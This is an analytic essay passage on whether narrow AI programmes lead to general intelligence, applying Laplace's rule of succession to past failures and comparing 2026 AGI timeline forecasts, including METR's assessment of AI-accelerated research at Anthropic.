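People often regard a task as proof of intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never required intelligence. This habit can make the sceptics' argument impossible to refute. The computer scientist Larry Tesler observed that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. JASON likewise found that AI's successes kept moving the boundary between existing AI and AGI, and correctly predicted that this would continue.

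The JASON group thought it might take general intelligence to tell whether anyone in a photograph would tip a street musician. Today's general-purpose models can discuss such a photograph, but hardly anyone regards this as evidence that AGI has arrived.

Critics are sometimes right to drop a task from the definition of intelligence after a machine masters it. People once thought that playing chess well required a broadly intelligent mind, and they were right to change their view when Deep Blue showed that it did not. The same reasoning does not justify dismissing language models, because a model that discusses a photograph can also help with a contract or a computer program. If critics drop every task as soon as a machine can do it, no evidence could ever count against the claim that narrow work does not lead to general intelligence. The best protection is to write down a test for AGI before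 any machine passes it.

### How much a few failures can show

The number of past programmes seems large, but only a few were big, well documented and intended to lead to something more general. Suppose there were ten and all of them failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if one begins by treating every possible success rate, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that at least one of the next *m* attempts succeeds is

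*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With ten past failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The chance that at least one of the next ten succeeds is 10 in 21, or about 48%. With 50 past failures, the chance of at least one success in the next ten falls to 16%. Few people would bet at these odds, because Laplace's starting assumption is very generous to a project as difficult as AGI. A sceptic could reasonably start with a much lower estimate. But the low final estimate would then come mostly from that starting point, because ten failures are too few to justify it on their own.

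The formula also assumes that the attempts are separate trials with the same chance of success. The three original applications of Strategic Computing all relied on expert systems, so their failure to lead to general intelligence is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Most programmes before 2010 lacked the data and computing power that later made neural networks successful.

Methods have changed even more since 2017, which weakens the premise that future programmes will resemble past ones. A defence ministry that wanted a supply planner in 1985 had to pay people to write rules, and the planner could do nothing else. Today the ministry might start with a commercial language model and train it on supply problems. The software would then have broad abilities despite the programme's narrow purpose. A record that consists mostly of expert systems and separate recognisers is weak evidence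 of what such a programme might contribute.

The sceptics' conclusion is much stronger when the failures have a known cause. Target recognisers, for example, cannot take on other tasks because their outputs and training are fixed. That explanation would be convincing even if engineers had built only three of them. Without such an explanation, past failures justify some doubt but no firm prediction.

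### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

JASON's caution was ordinary for its time. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and a new group surveyed in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Researchers who answered both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076, even though the first GPT models appeared between the two surveys.

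The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent outside view, based on a survey in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

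Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

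| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as the institute defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

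### Why the forecasts differ

AI could take over research at its own developer without meeting the panel's definition, which requires it to outperform professionals in every occupation. Governments may care about other milestones. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions based on standard tests were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes.

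But definitions can't explain most of the gap, because AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet most of the panel's definition. The forecasters also had different evidence. The panel answered about six months before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest influence on their new dates. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed.

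*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

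Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that even if METR is right, it measured only progress in AI research. Becoming superhuman at law, medicine or management might require data from those fields that faster AI research would not supply. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

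Tadepalli doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times faster. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. On the same assumptions, an OpenAI survey implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI asked its staff how much the newest models were worth to them compared with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI. Even so, Tadepalli is right that the step from AI research to every other profession is the weakest part of the case for 2027.

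The record of past forecasts favours earlier dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

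In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

These errors are a good reason to think 2050 is too late, but they do not show that 2027 is right. Much professional work, unlike mathematics, lacks answers that people or programs can check, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. Forecasters can also overreact to recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

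The dispute over 2027 is partly about whether skill at one job can lead to general intelligence. Lifland and colleagues expect a machine that masters one profession, AI research, to produce much broader machines soon afterwards. This is more plausible for AI research than for recognising tanks, because AI research produces better AI. But developers would build such a machine from a general-purpose model, so its success would not show that a narrow system can become general by itself.

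None of these forecasts depends on narrow military programmes, and all of them leave such programmes much less time to contribute than the 66 years between the Georgetown demonstration and GPT-3. A method invented for a military system in 2027 would have 23 years to influence AGI if companies reach it in 2050, but might have only months if Lifland and colleagues are right. A useful method can spread quickly, as GPT-3 came only three years after the Transformer. But AI companies would have to adopt the method, and they would use it to improve models that are already general-purpose.
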